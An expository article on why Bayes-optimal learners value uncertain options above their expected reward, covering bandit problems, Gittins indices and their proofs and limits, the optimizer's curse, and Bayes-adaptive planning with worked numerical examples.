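# Why Bayes-optimal learners value uncertain options above their expected reward

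## A known reward against an uncertain one

A Bayes-optimal learner is a decision-maker, human or machine, that assigns explicit probabilities to the possible rewards of its options and maximizes its expected total reward, taking into account everything it will learn along the way. It will often choose an option whose reward it knows poorly over one whose reward it knows well, even when the well-known option has the higher expected reward. The uncertainty premium is the most expected reward per step that the learner will give up to choose the poorly known option. This premium follows from ordinary probability calculation and doesn't require building curiosity into the learner.

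Two other views of uncertain options are common, and both have good reasons behind them. One is that a learner that cares only about expected reward should rank options by expected reward, so uncertainty doesn't change an option's value. The other is that uncertainty is a reason for caution, so an uncertain option should count for less than its expected reward. Much of the disagreement depends on how many later choices can use what the learner has learned, and on who makes those choices. Two further questions are how far an uncertain option's value can exceed its expected reward, and whether trained machines and people choose as the calculation prescribes.

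### Options, beliefs and horizons

The simplest setting for the premium is the bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses from a fixed set of options, also called "arms". Each option has its own reward distribution, which the learner's choices do not change. The learner sees only the reward of the option it chose. Lattimore and Szepesvári, in *Bandit Algorithms*, trace the problem to a 1933 article by William R. Thompson on medical trials. The name came in the 1950s from experiments by Frederick Mosteller and Robert Bush, in which people played a machine with two levers, each with random pay-offs; "one-armed bandit" was already slang for a slot machine. Kaufmann and Garivier (2017), in *Learning the Distribution with Largest Mean*, give the medical version. A doctor has several treatments for one symptom, does not know how well they work, sees after each patient whether the treatment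 succeeded, and wants to heal as many patients as possible. A treatment that has rarely been tried may be less likely to help the current patient, but trying it could still teach the doctor something that helps later patients.

The learner's probability distribution over an unknown quantity is its prior before it sees data and its posterior afterwards. Suppose an option pays either 1 or 0, with an unknown probability of paying 1, and the learner starts with a uniform prior, so every probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes how to update this prior. The learner starts with a count of one success and one failure, and adds one to the matching count after each result. The posterior mean, which is the option's expected reward given the results so far, is the success count divided by the sum of the two counts.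 It is 1/2 at the start, 2/3 after one success, 1/3 after one failure, 3/4 after two successes, and 1/2 again after one success and one failure.

The next reward from this option is unpredictable for two reasons. The first is the prior width, which is the spread of the learner's belief about the option's mean reward. Under the uniform prior, this belief has a standard deviation of about 0.29. The second is observation noise, the variation of single rewards around the true mean, which would remain even if the learner knew that mean exactly. A coin that the learner knows to be fair has observation noise but no prior width. Only the width can shrink with experience, and noise matters mainly because it slows the shrinking. Here, a safe option is one whose expected reward the learner knows exactly, whether it gives the same reward every time or is a coin with a known bias. The calculation is the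 same in both cases.

The horizon is the number of remaining choices whose rewards count. Some problems have no fixed end and instead use a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward's weight for each further step. The weights add up to 1/(1 - discount factor), so a factor of 0.9 corresponds to an effective horizon of ten steps. A myopic learner counts only the reward of the present step. A Bayes-optimal learner maximises expected total reward over the whole horizon, under its own prior and taking all future learning into account. Because optimality is relative to that prior, a learner with a badly mistaken prior can be Bayes-optimal and still do poorly.

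Kaufmann (2016), in *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation*, explains that dynamic programming can in principle find the best plan by treating the learner's current posterior as the state of the problem and working backwards from the last choice. The number of possible posteriors makes this difficult. When options give a reward of 1 or 0, a state is a tally of wins and losses for every option, and according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the number of such tallies grows as the horizon raised to twice the number of options. With one uncertain option, one safe option and only two or three choices to make, the whole calculation fits on a page.

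The size of the premium comes from a comparison with the safe option. Raise the safe reward until the learner is indifferent between trying the uncertain option and staying with the safe one. That break-even value, minus the posterior mean of the uncertain option, is the uncertainty premium. (For a learner that discounts over an endless future, the break-even value has a name of its own, the Gittins index.)

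### Two choices, then three

Suppose the uncertain option is the one above, with a uniform prior and mean 0.5, and the safe option pays 0.52. The learner chooses twice. Taking the safe option both times earns 0.52 + 0.52 = 1.04. Taking the safe option first and the uncertain one second earns an expected 0.52 + 0.5 = 1.02, because the learner can't use what it learns on the last step.

Now suppose it tries the uncertain option first. The first step has an expected reward of 0.5. Half the time the result is a success, the posterior mean rises to 2/3, and the learner stays with the option because 2/3 is more than 0.52. The other half of the time the result is a failure, the posterior mean drops to 1/3, and the learner switches to the safe option. The total is

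0.5 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.52 = 1.093.

So the learner should try the option with the lower expected reward. It gives up 0.02 on the first step and expects to get back more than that on the second.

To find the premium, we replace 0.52 with an unknown safe reward s. With one choice left, the learner only compares s with 0.5, so the break-even value is 1/2 and the premium is zero. With two choices left, trying the uncertain option first is worth 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × s = 5/6 + s/2, as long as s lies between 1/3 and 2/3. Taking the safe reward both times is worth 2s. The two are equal when 3s/2 = 5/6, so the break-even value is s = 5/9, or about 0.556.

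Three choices take one more layer, and the calculation starts from the back. Suppose the first trial was a success, so that the posterior mean is 2/3 and two choices remain. A second trial has expected reward 2/3. With probability 2/3 it succeeds, the mean goes to 3/4 and the learner stays; with probability 1/3 it fails, the mean returns to 1/2 and the learner takes s. That is worth 2/3 + 2/3 × 3/4 + 1/3 × s = 7/6 + s/3 for any s between 1/2 and 3/4, and it beats 2s whenever s is below 7/10. After a first trial that failed, the posterior mean is 1/3 with two choices left. Another trial would be worth 1/3 + s (even a success now would only bring the mean back up to 1/2), and two safe steps are worth 2s, so the learner gives the option up. Putting the branches together, trying first is worth

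1/2 + 1/2 × (7/6 + s/3) + 1/2 × 2s = 13/12 + 7s/6.

Three safe steps are worth 3s. Setting the two equal gives 11s/6 = 13/12, so s = 13/22, or about 0.591.

| Choices left | Break-even safe reward | Premium over the mean of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 = 0.500 | 0 |
| 2 | 5/9 ≈ 0.556 | 1/18 ≈ 0.056 |
| 3 | 13/22 ≈ 0.591 | 1/11 ≈ 0.091 |

The three-choice comparison leaves out the plan of taking the safe reward now and trying the uncertain option later, which never helps at the break-even point. The learner gains no information from a safe step, so it would face the next choice with the same belief and less time. The three-choice break-even of 13/22 is already above the two-choice break-even of 5/9, so it would take the safe reward again. Berry and Fristedt (1979), in *Bernoulli One-Armed Bandits*, proved that a learner who chooses the known option once should keep choosing it, for a broad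 class of ways of weighting future steps that includes a fixed horizon and steady discounting. *Structural Properties of Bayesian Bandits with Exponential Family Distributions* (2011) gives the consequence for other kinds of reward, which is that the learner only has to decide when to stop trying the uncertain option, and a single break-even value determines whether to start.

A second way to get the same fractions makes them easier to understand. Kaufmann interprets the break-even value as a price, the most a player should pay per play for an uncertain option that it can drop at any time. At that price, expected payments equal expected rewards, so the price is the expected total reward divided by the expected number of plays. In the three-choice problem, the player always makes the first play, makes the second only after a success (probability 1/2), and makes the third only after two successes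 (probability 1/3), for an average of 11/6 plays. The expected total reward is 1/2 + 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 3/4 = 13/12. Dividing this by 11/6 gives 13/22 again. The average reward per play is above 0.5 because the player makes the later plays only after successes.

### Why the future payoff is a maximum

What drives all of this is the learner's freedom to respond to what it sees. It can exploit good news by staying and cut bad news short by leaving. Write m for the posterior mean after the first trial. On the last step the learner takes the better of m and s, so its expected reward there is max(m, s). Before the trial it does not know what m will be, and it has to average:

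E[max(m, s)] ≥ max(E[m], s).

E is the expectation under the learner's present belief. The inequality holds because the larger of two numbers is never below either of them, so its average cannot be below either average. The two sides are equal only when no possible result would change the learner's choice.

With s at 0.52, the left side is 1/2 × 2/3 + 1/2 × 0.52 = 0.593 and the right side is 0.52, so the learner gives up 0.02 on the first step and gains 0.073 on the second. If the learner had to commit to both choices in advance, the gain would disappear, and two pulls of the uncertain option would be worth 1.00 against 1.04 for two safe rewards. The inequality also implies that the premium cannot be negative in a problem of this kind. When the safe reward equals the posterior mean, trying the uncertain option sacrifices no expected reward on the first step, and the information it provides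 cannot reduce expected reward later. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) states the same property for normally distributed rewards and beliefs, where the break-even value is at least the posterior mean for every belief and every horizon.

The same maximum appears in "Pandora's box", a search problem from economics. *The Gittins Index* (Scully and Terenin, 2025) works through a version in which a searcher has a reward of 10 in hand and may pay 1 to open a closed box, which holds 14 or nothing with equal probability. She can keep only one reward. On its own, the box is worth 1/2 × 14 - 1 = 6, less than the 10 in hand. But she can still take the 10 if the box is empty, so she ends up with 14 half the time and 10 the other half, for an expected 11 after the fee. Opening the box is worthwhile as long as the reward in hand is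 below 12, the box's break-even value. A second box, which also costs 1 to open, holds 18 with probability 1/5 and otherwise nothing. On its own it is worth only 2.6, but its break-even value is 13. The searcher does best to open this second box first, even though its average contents are lower, for an expected total of 11.4 against 11.3 in the other order.

In an example from Russo and colleagues, a learner chooses among three options. The first has paid off 600 times in 1,000 trials and the second 400 times in 1,000. The learner has tried the third only a handful of times, and expects 0.4 from it as well. The second and third options therefore differ only in how much the learner knows about them, and a myopic learner would ignore both. With many steps left, however, the third is worth trying and the second is not, because under the learner's beliefs the third has about an 18 per cent chance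 of being the best option and the second has practically none.

### Risk and overestimation

The learner in these calculations is risk-neutral. It adds up expected rewards and ignores their spread, so the premium does not reflect a fondness for gambling. With one choice left, it values the uncertain option at only 0.5, even though the gamble on that step is the same as before. It also never values a coin it knows to be fair above the coin's expected reward. The two-choice plan is a bad one for anybody who mainly wants to avoid coming out behind. If the safe option pays exactly 0.52 each time, trying the uncertain option first leaves the learner with less than the safe total of 1.04 in two cases out of three. It gets 0.52 in total after an initial failure (probability 1/2), 1 after a success and then a failure (probability 1/6), and 2 after two successes (probability 1/3), for an average of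 1.093. A sufficiently risk-averse person could accept all these numbers and still reasonably choose the safe option.

The learner does not overestimate the uncertain option. Its expected reward for that option is 0.5 before the trial, and the two posterior means it might hold afterwards, 2/3 and 1/3, also average to 0.5. It tries the option even though it expects to do slightly worse on that step. Some algorithms get similar behaviour by raising the estimate with an exploration bonus, an amount set by a fixed rule and added to the estimated reward of options they have seldom tried. The best known of these algorithms, UCB ("upper confidence bound"), adds a bonus that shrinks as it tries an option more often and otherwise grows slowly with time. Lattimore points out that the two approaches differ greatly near the end of a run. The Bayesian break-even value falls back towards the option's observed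 average as the remaining choices run out, while the UCB figure keeps growing.

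## The case that exact optimality requires the premium

Many real problems involve several uncertain options at once. A doctor may have to choose among four new treatments with no established alternative. For a large class of such problems, a theorem shows that the learner earns the highest expected total reward by ranking the options by their break-even values, premium included. If ranking by posterior mean leads it to pick a different option, its expected total reward is lower.

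### From one uncertain option to several

In 1956, Russell Bradt, S. M. Johnson and Samuel Karlin solved the problem with one uncertain option, one safe option and a fixed number of choices. According to Lattimore's summary, their solution gives the uncertain option an "index" that depends only on the learner's current belief about it and the number of choices left. This index is the break-even value, which was 5/9 in the example with two choices and 13/22 in the example with three.

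With several uncertain options, working backwards from the last choice soon becomes impractical. Chakravorty and Mahajan (2014), in *Multi-Armed Bandits, Gittins Index, and Its Calculation*, note that if each option can be in m states, n options together can be in m^n. Five options with 100 possible beliefs about each therefore have ten billion combined states. Weber, in *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, retells Peter Whittle's story of a well-known colleague who was asked what he would say if he heard that the problem had been solved, and who answered that it was not the kind of problem that can be solved.

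John Gittins and D. M. Jones presented a solution at a statisticians' meeting in Budapest in 1972 and published it in 1974. Gittins followed with his own paper in 1979. Gittins and Jones assumed an endless future and a constant discount factor, which let the learner compute one number for each option, now called the Gittins index, without looking at the other options. The learner then chooses the option with the highest index. In the example with five options, this turns one problem with ten billion states into five problems with 100 states each.

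### Two definitions of the index

The first definition is a ratio. Write β for the discount factor and r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on for the rewards of successive plays of one option. A stopping rule determines when the player quits, using only the results so far. (Weber's example of a rule that breaks this condition is a rhyme by David Kendall about toast, which advises waiting until it smokes and then taking off seven seconds.) Let τ be the number of plays before quitting, which must be at least one. The Gittins index is the highest value that any stopping rule can give to

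E[r₀ + βr₁ + … + β^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + β + … + β^(τ−1)].

The top is the expected discounted reward and the bottom is the expected discounted number of plays.

If the option has a uniform prior, the discount factor is 0.75, and the player quits at the first failure, then the first play is certain, the second happens with probability 1/2, the third with probability 1/3, and so on. The denominator of the ratio is therefore 1 + 0.75/2 + 0.75²/3 + … = 1.848. The chance that each play happens and succeeds is 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and so on, so the numerator is 1/2 + 0.75/3 + 0.75²/4 + … = 1.131, and the ratio is 0.612. The player does slightly better by continuing after a single failure that follows two successes, while still quitting if the second play fails. The best possible rule gives 0.6211.

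The second definition extends Kaufmann's price per play to an endless, discounted future. A casino charges a gambler a fixed amount λ for each play. The gambler has to play once and can then quit whenever he likes. The fair charge is the highest λ at which he can avoid an expected loss. Expected payments again equal expected rewards at that price, so the fair charge equals the best ratio in the first definition.

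### Why the index is never below the posterior mean

As in the fixed-horizon problems, the premium can't be negative. The index is the highest ratio over all stopping rules, and stopping after a single play gives a ratio equal to the posterior mean.

A second rule shows when the index is strictly higher. The player makes one play, quits if the posterior mean has not risen, and otherwise plays once more and then quits. Let μ be the posterior mean before the first play, p the probability that the mean rises, and h its average value when it does. The ratio is

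(μ + βp·h) / (1 + βp).

This is a weighted average of μ and h, with weights 1 and βp. Since h is greater than μ, the average exceeds μ whenever β and p are both above zero. p is zero only if no result can raise the posterior mean, and then no result can lower it either, since the possible posterior means always average to the present one. So a learner that gives any weight to the future has a positive premium for every option whose posterior mean could still change. For the uniform prior at a discount factor of 0.75, this crude rule already gives (0.5 + 0.75 × 1/2 × 2/3) / (1 + 0.75 × 1/2), or 0.545.

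### Computing the index

Searching through all stopping rules is impractical. *Practical Calculation of Gittins Indices for Multi-armed Bandits* (Edwards, 2019) uses calibration, which pairs the uncertain option with a safe option that gives a reward of λ per step. Here too, a learner that switches to the safe option never has a reason to switch back. Whittle called this permanent switch the retirement option.

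Suppose the rewards are 1 or 0, and the learner's counts stand at a successes and b failures. Let V(a, b) be the most that it can expect to gain, in discounted total, over taking λ forever. Then

V(a, b) = max{ m − λ + β[ m·V(a+1, b) + (1 − m)·V(a, b+1) ], 0 }, where m = a/(a + b).

The first entry is the value of playing the uncertain option now and acting well afterwards, and the zero is the value of retiring. The Gittins index is the lowest λ at which V(a, b) is zero.

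The recursion has no natural last step, so Edwards cuts it off after a chosen number of plays and assumes that the learner learns nothing from then on. At the cut-off, the learner commits to whichever option looks better, for a gain of m − λ per step forever or nothing. With the cut-off after a single play of the untried option, and a discount factor of 0.75, a success leads to a permanent gain worth 4 × (2/3 − λ), and a failure leads to retirement. The value of playing is

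0.5 − λ + 0.75 × 1/2 × 4 × (2/3 − λ) = 1.5 − 2.5λ,

which reaches zero at λ = 0.600. Moving the cut-off to two plays gives 0.618, and to four plays 0.620. The figures settle quickly because discounting shrinks the later rewards, and because a learner that has played an option many times already has a good estimate of its mean.

We can find the λ at which V reaches zero by bisection, which repeatedly halves the range that contains it. The index of the untried option must lie between 0.5 and 1. At λ = 0.75 the recursion gives zero, so the index is no higher than 0.75. It gives zero again at 0.625 but a positive number at 0.5625, so the index lies between those two values. Six halvings narrow the range to between 0.617 and 0.625, and thirteen make it narrower than 0.0001. Edwards wrote his paper partly to answer the common belief that Gittins indices are too hard to compute for practical use.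 His program found the indices of 5,151 different beliefs to this accuracy in just over four minutes on one ordinary processor.

*Gittens Index* (2019), a page on statistics.com that misspells the name, reprints some of the values from Gittins's 1979 paper, for a discount factor of 0.75. Three of them are for options with equal counts of success and failure:

| Successes, failures | Posterior mean | Standard deviation of belief | Gittins index | Premium |
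|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.5 | 0.289 | 0.6211 | 0.1211 |
| 2, 2 | 0.5 | 0.224 | 0.5760 | 0.0760 |
| 3, 3 | 0.5 | 0.189 | 0.5554 | 0.0554 |

The counts include one success and one failure for the uniform prior, so the first row is an untried option. The page describes the counts as completed plays, but Edwards's recursion reproduces the figures only if the first row is the uniform prior. A learner that ranked options by posterior mean would value all three equally. If a safe option gave a reward of 0.57, a Bayes-optimal learner would still try either of the first two, but not the third.

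An option with a lower posterior mean can also come out ahead of another uncertain option. Weber gives an example with two drugs and a discount factor of 0.9. The first drug has counts of 2 successes and 3 failures, for a posterior mean of 0.400 and an index of 0.5163. The second has counts of 6 and 7, for a posterior mean of 0.462 and an index of 0.5156. The next patient should get the first drug, although it is less likely to work on that patient. (Weber states the two means as 3/7 and 7/15, which do not match the counts in his table, but the first drug has the lower mean either way.)

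### The theorem and its conditions

The Gittins index theorem states that a learner maximizes its expected discounted reward by always choosing the option with the highest index. Chakravorty and Mahajan list features of the problem that make this true. The learner plays exactly one option at each step. The other options do not change, and neither do the learner's beliefs about them. The reward depends only on the current state of the option in play, which rules out, for example, a fee for switching between options. The options also have to be independent, so that a result from one carries no information about another. The discount factor has to be constant and the number of steps infinite.

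A standard bandit problem with separate priors and constant discounting meets these conditions. Two doses of the same drug would not, because a good result at one dose is evidence about the other. Machines that wear out or recover while idle would not meet them either.

In Scully and Terenin's version of the theorem, a policy is optimal if *and only if* it always selects an option with the highest index. So in any problem that meets the theorem's conditions, a learner that ignores the premium loses expected reward whenever doing so leads it to choose an option without the highest index.

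### The fair-charge proof

Mathematicians have proved the theorem in many ways since the 1970s, and Weber lists some twenty papers that prove or recast it. Weber's own proof, in *On the Gittins Index for Multiarmed Bandits* (1992), is the most intuitive and builds on the casino and its charge per play.

The gambler starts with one option at its fair charge. If the results are bad, the index falls below the charge and he wants to quit. The casino then lowers the charge to the current index, which makes it just worthwhile for him to continue. The casino never raises the charge again, even if the index recovers. This "prevailing charge" is therefore the lowest value the index has had so far. For the untried option in the table, the charge starts at 0.6211. A success on the first play raises the index to 0.7465, but the charge stays at 0.6211. If the second play is a failure, the index drops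 to 0.5760 and so does the charge.

The gambler now has several options and pays the prevailing charge of whichever one he plays. The proof relies on three facts about his position.

1. He can't expect to make a profit, whatever policy he follows. To profit overall he would have to profit on at least one option, and the casino sets each option's charges so that the best he can do on it is break even.
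2. The policy that pays the casino the most is to play the option with the highest prevailing charge at every step. Each option's charges form a sequence that never rises, and moving between options does not alter the sequence. In Weber's example, one option has charges of 10, 10, 9, 5, … and another has charges of 20, 15, 7, 4, …. Taking the highest available charge each time gives 20, 15, 10, 10, 9, 7, 5, …, which puts the largest charges first, where discounting reduces them least.
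3. If he always plays the option with the highest index, he breaks even exactly. He would fall short only by leaving an option while its index was above its charge, since he would then be giving up plays on favourable terms. A gambler who follows the index never does this.

The first fact means that no policy's expected discounted rewards exceed its expected discounted charges. The second means that no policy pays more in charges than the index policy, and the third means that the index policy earns exactly what it pays. So no other policy can earn more than the index policy.

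The proof also shows why the discount factor has to be constant. If the gambler leaves an option alone for ten steps, all its later rewards and charges shrink by the same factor, β^10, so a fair charge is still fair when he returns. If play instead ends at a fixed step, waiting leaves him fewer chances to use what he learns about the option, so its fair charge falls while he plays something else.

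### Where exact optimality ends

Lattimore gives an example in which this effect makes the index rule fail. A learner makes two choices between two uncertain options, both with normally distributed rewards and an observation noise of variance 1. Its belief about the first option has mean 0 and variance 1. Its belief about the second has variance 1/2 and can have any mean. At the first choice, the first option's index is 0.195, and the second's is its mean plus 0.113. A learner following the index therefore starts with the second option once its mean exceeds about 0.082, but the exact threshold is about 0.116.

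Between these two thresholds, a learner that follows the index makes a mistake. If the second option's mean is 0.1, the learner starts with it and expects a total of 0.318 over the two steps, but starting with the first option would give 0.335. The mistake arises because the index includes the value of what the learner would find out from a first trial of the second option. If the learner plays the first option first, only one step remains, and on the last step an option is worth no more than its posterior mean.

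Although the index rule fails here, the optimal learner still gives up some expected reward for information. A learner that ranked options by posterior mean would start with the second option whenever its mean was above zero. The exact learner starts with the more uncertain option until the second option's mean reaches 0.116, so it is willing to give up more expected reward for information than the index rule is.

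In Lattimore's simulations with two options and short horizons, the index strategy behaved almost identically to the exact Bayesian strategy. Scully and Terenin call the optimality theorem "rather fragile" because small changes to the problem can break both the theorem and its proof, but they also describe problems outside its conditions in which the index performs very well. When the options are correlated, or when a choice changes the situation the learner faces next, exact optimality generally requires planning over everything the learner knows at once.

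### Does discounting change the problem?

The theorem depends on discounting, and one may object that discounting was chosen for mathematical convenience. A doctor who uses a discount factor of 0.9 gives the patient ten places later about a third of the weight of the present patient. Few doctors would defend that, and a trial with 200 patients ends instead of continuing indefinitely. On this view, Gittins solved a related problem with a neat answer, and the premium could result from switching to that problem.

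There are two good replies. The first is that a discount factor can represent uncertainty about when the problem will end, rather than a preference for earlier rewards. If each step has a 0.9 probability of being followed by another, the tenth step after the present one happens with probability 0.9^10. A learner that values all rewards equally will then weight them exactly as a learner with a discount factor of 0.9 does. Lattimore notes this equivalence, though he thinks a different distribution over the unknown horizon would be more natural. With a constant chance of stopping, a trial that has already run for years has the same expected time left as one that began yesterday.

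The second reply is that the premium exists without discounting. The break-even values of 5/9 and 13/22 come from problems with a fixed number of equally weighted choices, as does the index of Bradt, Johnson and Karlin. Discounting makes it possible to compute each option's value separately when several are uncertain, so the objection does limit the theorem. In a trial with exactly 200 patients and four unknown treatments, the Gittins index only approximates the optimal policy.

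### The premium and the optimizer's curse

People who distrust uncertain options often have in mind the error that James Smith and Robert Winkler described in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Suppose three options are all worth 0, and a decision-maker has an unbiased estimate of each, with an independent, normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. If the decision-maker picks the option with the highest estimate, that estimate will be about 0.85 on average, even though the option is worth 0. This happens because choosing the highest estimate favours options whose errors happened to be positive. Noisier estimates increase this overestimate, which seems like a good reason to mark uncertain options down.

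Smith and Winkler propose combining each estimate with a prior and choosing the option with the highest posterior mean. This pulls noisier estimates further towards the prior, and if the prior is right, the chosen option is worth its posterior mean on average. A Bayes-optimal learner already makes this correction before adding any premium. For example, an option with a uniform prior that has succeeded on its only trial has an observed success rate of 1, which is a large overestimate on average. Its posterior mean is 2/3, and its Gittins index at a discount factor of 0.75 is 0.7465. Correcting for luck therefore lowers the figure by 0.333, and the value of further learning then raises it by 0.080.

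The two effects also arise under different conditions. The optimizer's curse can affect someone who makes only one choice, but the premium is zero in that case. The premium remains even when the learner's prior is exactly right and its predictions are correct on average. A learner that picks the untried option because its index is 0.6211 still predicts a reward of 0.5 on the next play.

All of this assumes that the prior is sound. If the prior is too optimistic about an option, the option's posterior mean will be too high, and the learner will waste trials on it. Lattimore proves that an index strategy with normally distributed beliefs eventually recovers from a bad prior, but warns that its losses before then can be much larger. A prior that is too pessimistic about an option can keep a bandit learner from making the trials that would correct the mistake, because the learner collects its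 own data, whereas in an ordinary prediction problem new data arrive whatever the forecaster believes and quickly correct a poor prior.

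## The same case when actions change the situation

A bandit learner faces the same options at every step, whatever it chose before. In most decisions, earlier choices change the later options. Ghavamzadeh, Mannor and colleagues (2015), in *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning*, describe an online shop that suggests products to a customer. After each suggestion the customer may add something to the basket, keep browsing or check out, so each suggestion affects which later ones are worth making. The shop doesn't know how customers will respond and has to learn this while trying to sell to them.

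The argument for the premium still applies when actions change the situation, but the learner may have to go many steps without reward before it learns anything, and it can no longer value each option separately.

### Adding the belief to the state

The standard model for these problems is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and probabilities of moving from one state to another, which depend only on the current state and the action taken. A learner that knows these probabilities can find the best plan by working backwards from the last step, but planning is harder when it doesn't know them.

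As in bandit problems, the solution is to treat the learner's belief as part of the state. Duff and Barto's *Local Bandit Approximation for Optimal Learning Problems* illustrates this with a process that has two states and two actions. Each action either leaves the process where it is or moves it to the other state, so there are four unknown probabilities, one for each state-action pair. The learner can keep two counts for each pair, one for staying and one for moving, and update them as it updates the counts of successes and failures in a bandit problem.

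The combination of the current state and all eight counts is a "hyperstate". The learner does not know the true probabilities, but it can calculate exactly how likely each next hyperstate is from the counts it already holds. This turns an unknown process on two states into a known process on a much larger set of hyperstates, called the Bayes-adaptive decision process, and ordinary planning applies to it. Duff and Barto trace the idea to a 1959 paper by Richard Bellman and Robert Kalaba. Guez, Silver and Dayan (2012), in *Efficient Bayes-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning using Sample-Based Search*, take their formulation from J. J. Martin's 1967 book *Bayesian Decision Problems and Markov Chains* and from Michael Duff's dissertation, *Optimal learning* (2002).

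Kolter and Ng (2009), in *Near-Bayesian Exploration in Polynomial Time*, write the Bellman equation, which defines the best achievable value, as follows. Let s be the state, b the belief and H the number of steps left. Then

V_H(s, b) = max over a of { R(s, a) + Σ_s′ P(s′ | b, s, a) · V_(H−1)(s′, b′) }.

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The sum runs over the possible next states s′, each weighted by the probability the learner assigns to it under b. After seeing the process move from s to s′, the learner will hold the belief b′.

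The premium arises because the last term of the equation contains b′ where a planner that ignored learning would put b. The equation has no separate term for exploration. A planner that ignored learning could still update its belief after every real step and plan again, but it would never choose an action in order to learn. Duff and Barto describe a method of this kind from 1965, which replaces every unknown probability with its current mean and follows the plan that would be best if those means were correct. If a very good plan looks bad at first, the method may never collect the information needed to correct the mistake.

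Planning with b′ can't lower the learner's expected total, for the same reason as in the two-choice bandit: the learner is free to respond to what it sees. (The learner still has to be in a position to respond, which an irreversible action can prevent.)

### A corridor with an uncertain end

In a small example that can be solved by hand, a learner starts at home, where staying put gives a reward of 1 per step. A corridor leads from home to a far end three moves away, and moving gives no reward. With probability 1/4, the far end gives 3 for every step the learner stays there; otherwise it gives nothing. The learner finds out which is true only when it arrives.

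The expected reward at the far end is 1/4 × 3 = 0.75 per step, which is less than the learner gets at home.

Suppose there are 20 steps left. If the learner walks to the end, it arrives with 17 steps left. If the reward is there, it stays and collects 3 × 17 = 51. If not, it walks home in three moves and collects 1 on each of the 14 steps that remain. The value of the last move into the far end is therefore

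0 + 1/4 × 51 + 3/4 × 14 = 23.25.

The first two moves give no reward and no information, so setting out is also worth 23.25. The learner should go, because staying at home is worth only 20.

With 10 steps left, it would arrive with 7 to go. It would collect 21 if the reward were there, and 4 after walking home if it were not:

0 + 1/4 × 21 + 3/4 × 4 = 8.25.

Staying is worth 10, so now the learner should stay. The prior and the rewards are the same in both cases, and only the horizon has changed.

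Planning with b instead of b′ gives a different answer for 20 steps. The planner assumes that when it reaches the far end, it will still believe the chance of a reward is 1/4. It could stay there for an expected 0.75 × 17 = 12.75 or walk home for 14. The last move is therefore worth 14 instead of 23.25, and the planner stays at home. It would do the same with a thousand steps left, because 0.75 per step is less than the 1 per step it gets at home, and it would never find out whether the reward was there.

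To find the break-even value, replace the home reward of 1 with an unknown s. For horizons of at least six steps, walking and staying are equally good when

s·H = 3/4 × (H − 3) + 3/4 × s × (H − 6),

which gives s = 3(H − 3)/(H + 18).

| Steps left | Value of staying (home reward 1) | Value of walking (home reward 1) | Break-even home reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 8.25 | 0.75 |
| 13 | 13 | 12.75 | 0.97 |
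| 14 | 14 | 14.25 | 1.03 |
| 20 | 20 | 23.25 | 1.34 |
| 50 | 50 | 68.25 | 2.07 |

The choice changes between 13 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the learner would give up a home reward of up to 1.34 to investigate an end with an expected reward of 0.75, a premium of 0.59. At 10 steps, the break-even value equals the expected reward because the value of the information exactly offsets the loss from walking there. With fewer steps, the break-even value falls below 0.75. This can't happen in a bandit problem, where the learner can reach every option immediately.

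Guez, Silver and Dayan (2014), in *Better Optimism By Bayes*, use a similar example to show how badly a learner can do if it explores without planning ahead. The learner starts in the middle of a corridor with a reward at one end, equally likely to be the left or the right. It uses Thompson sampling, a popular method that draws one possible environment at random from the posterior at each step and acts as if it were the true one. Since the belief doesn't change until the learner reaches an end, each step is equally likely to go left or right. If each end is ten moves away, the learner takes 100 steps on average to reach one, while a Bayes-optimal learner picks a direction and reaches an end in ten.

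Thompson sampling does even worse in the one-sided corridor. When many steps remain, it moves towards the far end with probability 1/4 and otherwise heads home or stays there. It takes 72 steps on average to get three moves from home.

### Why there is no index

The Gittins index theorem requires that an option doesn't change while the learner plays another one. The corridor breaks this condition on the first move. The action "stay" gives 1 at home but nothing after one move to the right, even though the learner hasn't tried it in between. We also can't value the walk by itself, because its value depends on what the learner can go back to and how long the return takes. Duff and Barto explain that bandits are special because their hyperstate consists only of the learner's information. Once there is also a physical state, every action affects the prospects of the others.

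Duff and Barto tried to recover something like an index by treating each state as a small bandit problem. Each action available in a state starts an excursion that lasts until the learner next returns to that state. The learner treats each excursion as one play of an option and computes the option's Gittins index, assuming that between returns it will follow the plan that is best under its current mean estimates. This captures some of the value of information, but it ignores how the learner might change its behavior during an excursion because of what it has just seen. Duff and Barto proposed the method without experimental results.

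Without an index, exact planning has to work through the hyperstates, and there are usually far too many. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues put the number reachable after t steps at |S|^t, where |S| is the number of ordinary states. With five states, this is about 9.8 million after ten steps and 95 trillion after twenty. Bellman called this the "problem of the expanding grid". The corridor avoids it because the belief can take only three values (1/4 before arrival, and 0 or 1 afterwards). If the far end gave its reward with an unknown probability, each step there would create new beliefs to plan for.

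### Planning by sampling

BAMCP (Guez, Silver and Dayan, 2012) approximates the exact solution by simulating possible futures. Before each real action, it repeats the following steps as often as time allows.

1. Draw one complete environment at random from the learner's current posterior.
2. Simulate a run in that environment, starting from the learner's current state.
3. Record the total reward of the run under every action along the way. The records form a tree, with a separate branch for each sequence of actions and observations.
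4. In later simulations, favour the actions with the highest average reward so far on the current branch, while still trying the others from time to time.

The learner then takes the real action with the highest average.

In the corridor, about a quarter of the sampled environments have a reward at the far end. Runs that reach the end split into two branches. If the learner has seen the reward, the best action is to stay, and if it has seen nothing, the best action is to walk home. Before the far end, runs in both kinds of environment share the same branches, so the search has to choose one action for both and can't use knowledge the learner wouldn't have yet. With enough runs, the average for walking approaches the exact value of 23.25.

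The algorithm saves a great deal of computation by never updating the belief inside a simulation. The updates are unnecessary because, among the runs that reach a given branch, each environment appears in proportion to its posterior probability given that sequence of observations. Guez and colleagues prove this equivalence and use it to show that the algorithm's estimates converge to the Bayes-optimal values as the number of simulations grows, up to a small error from cutting off long runs.

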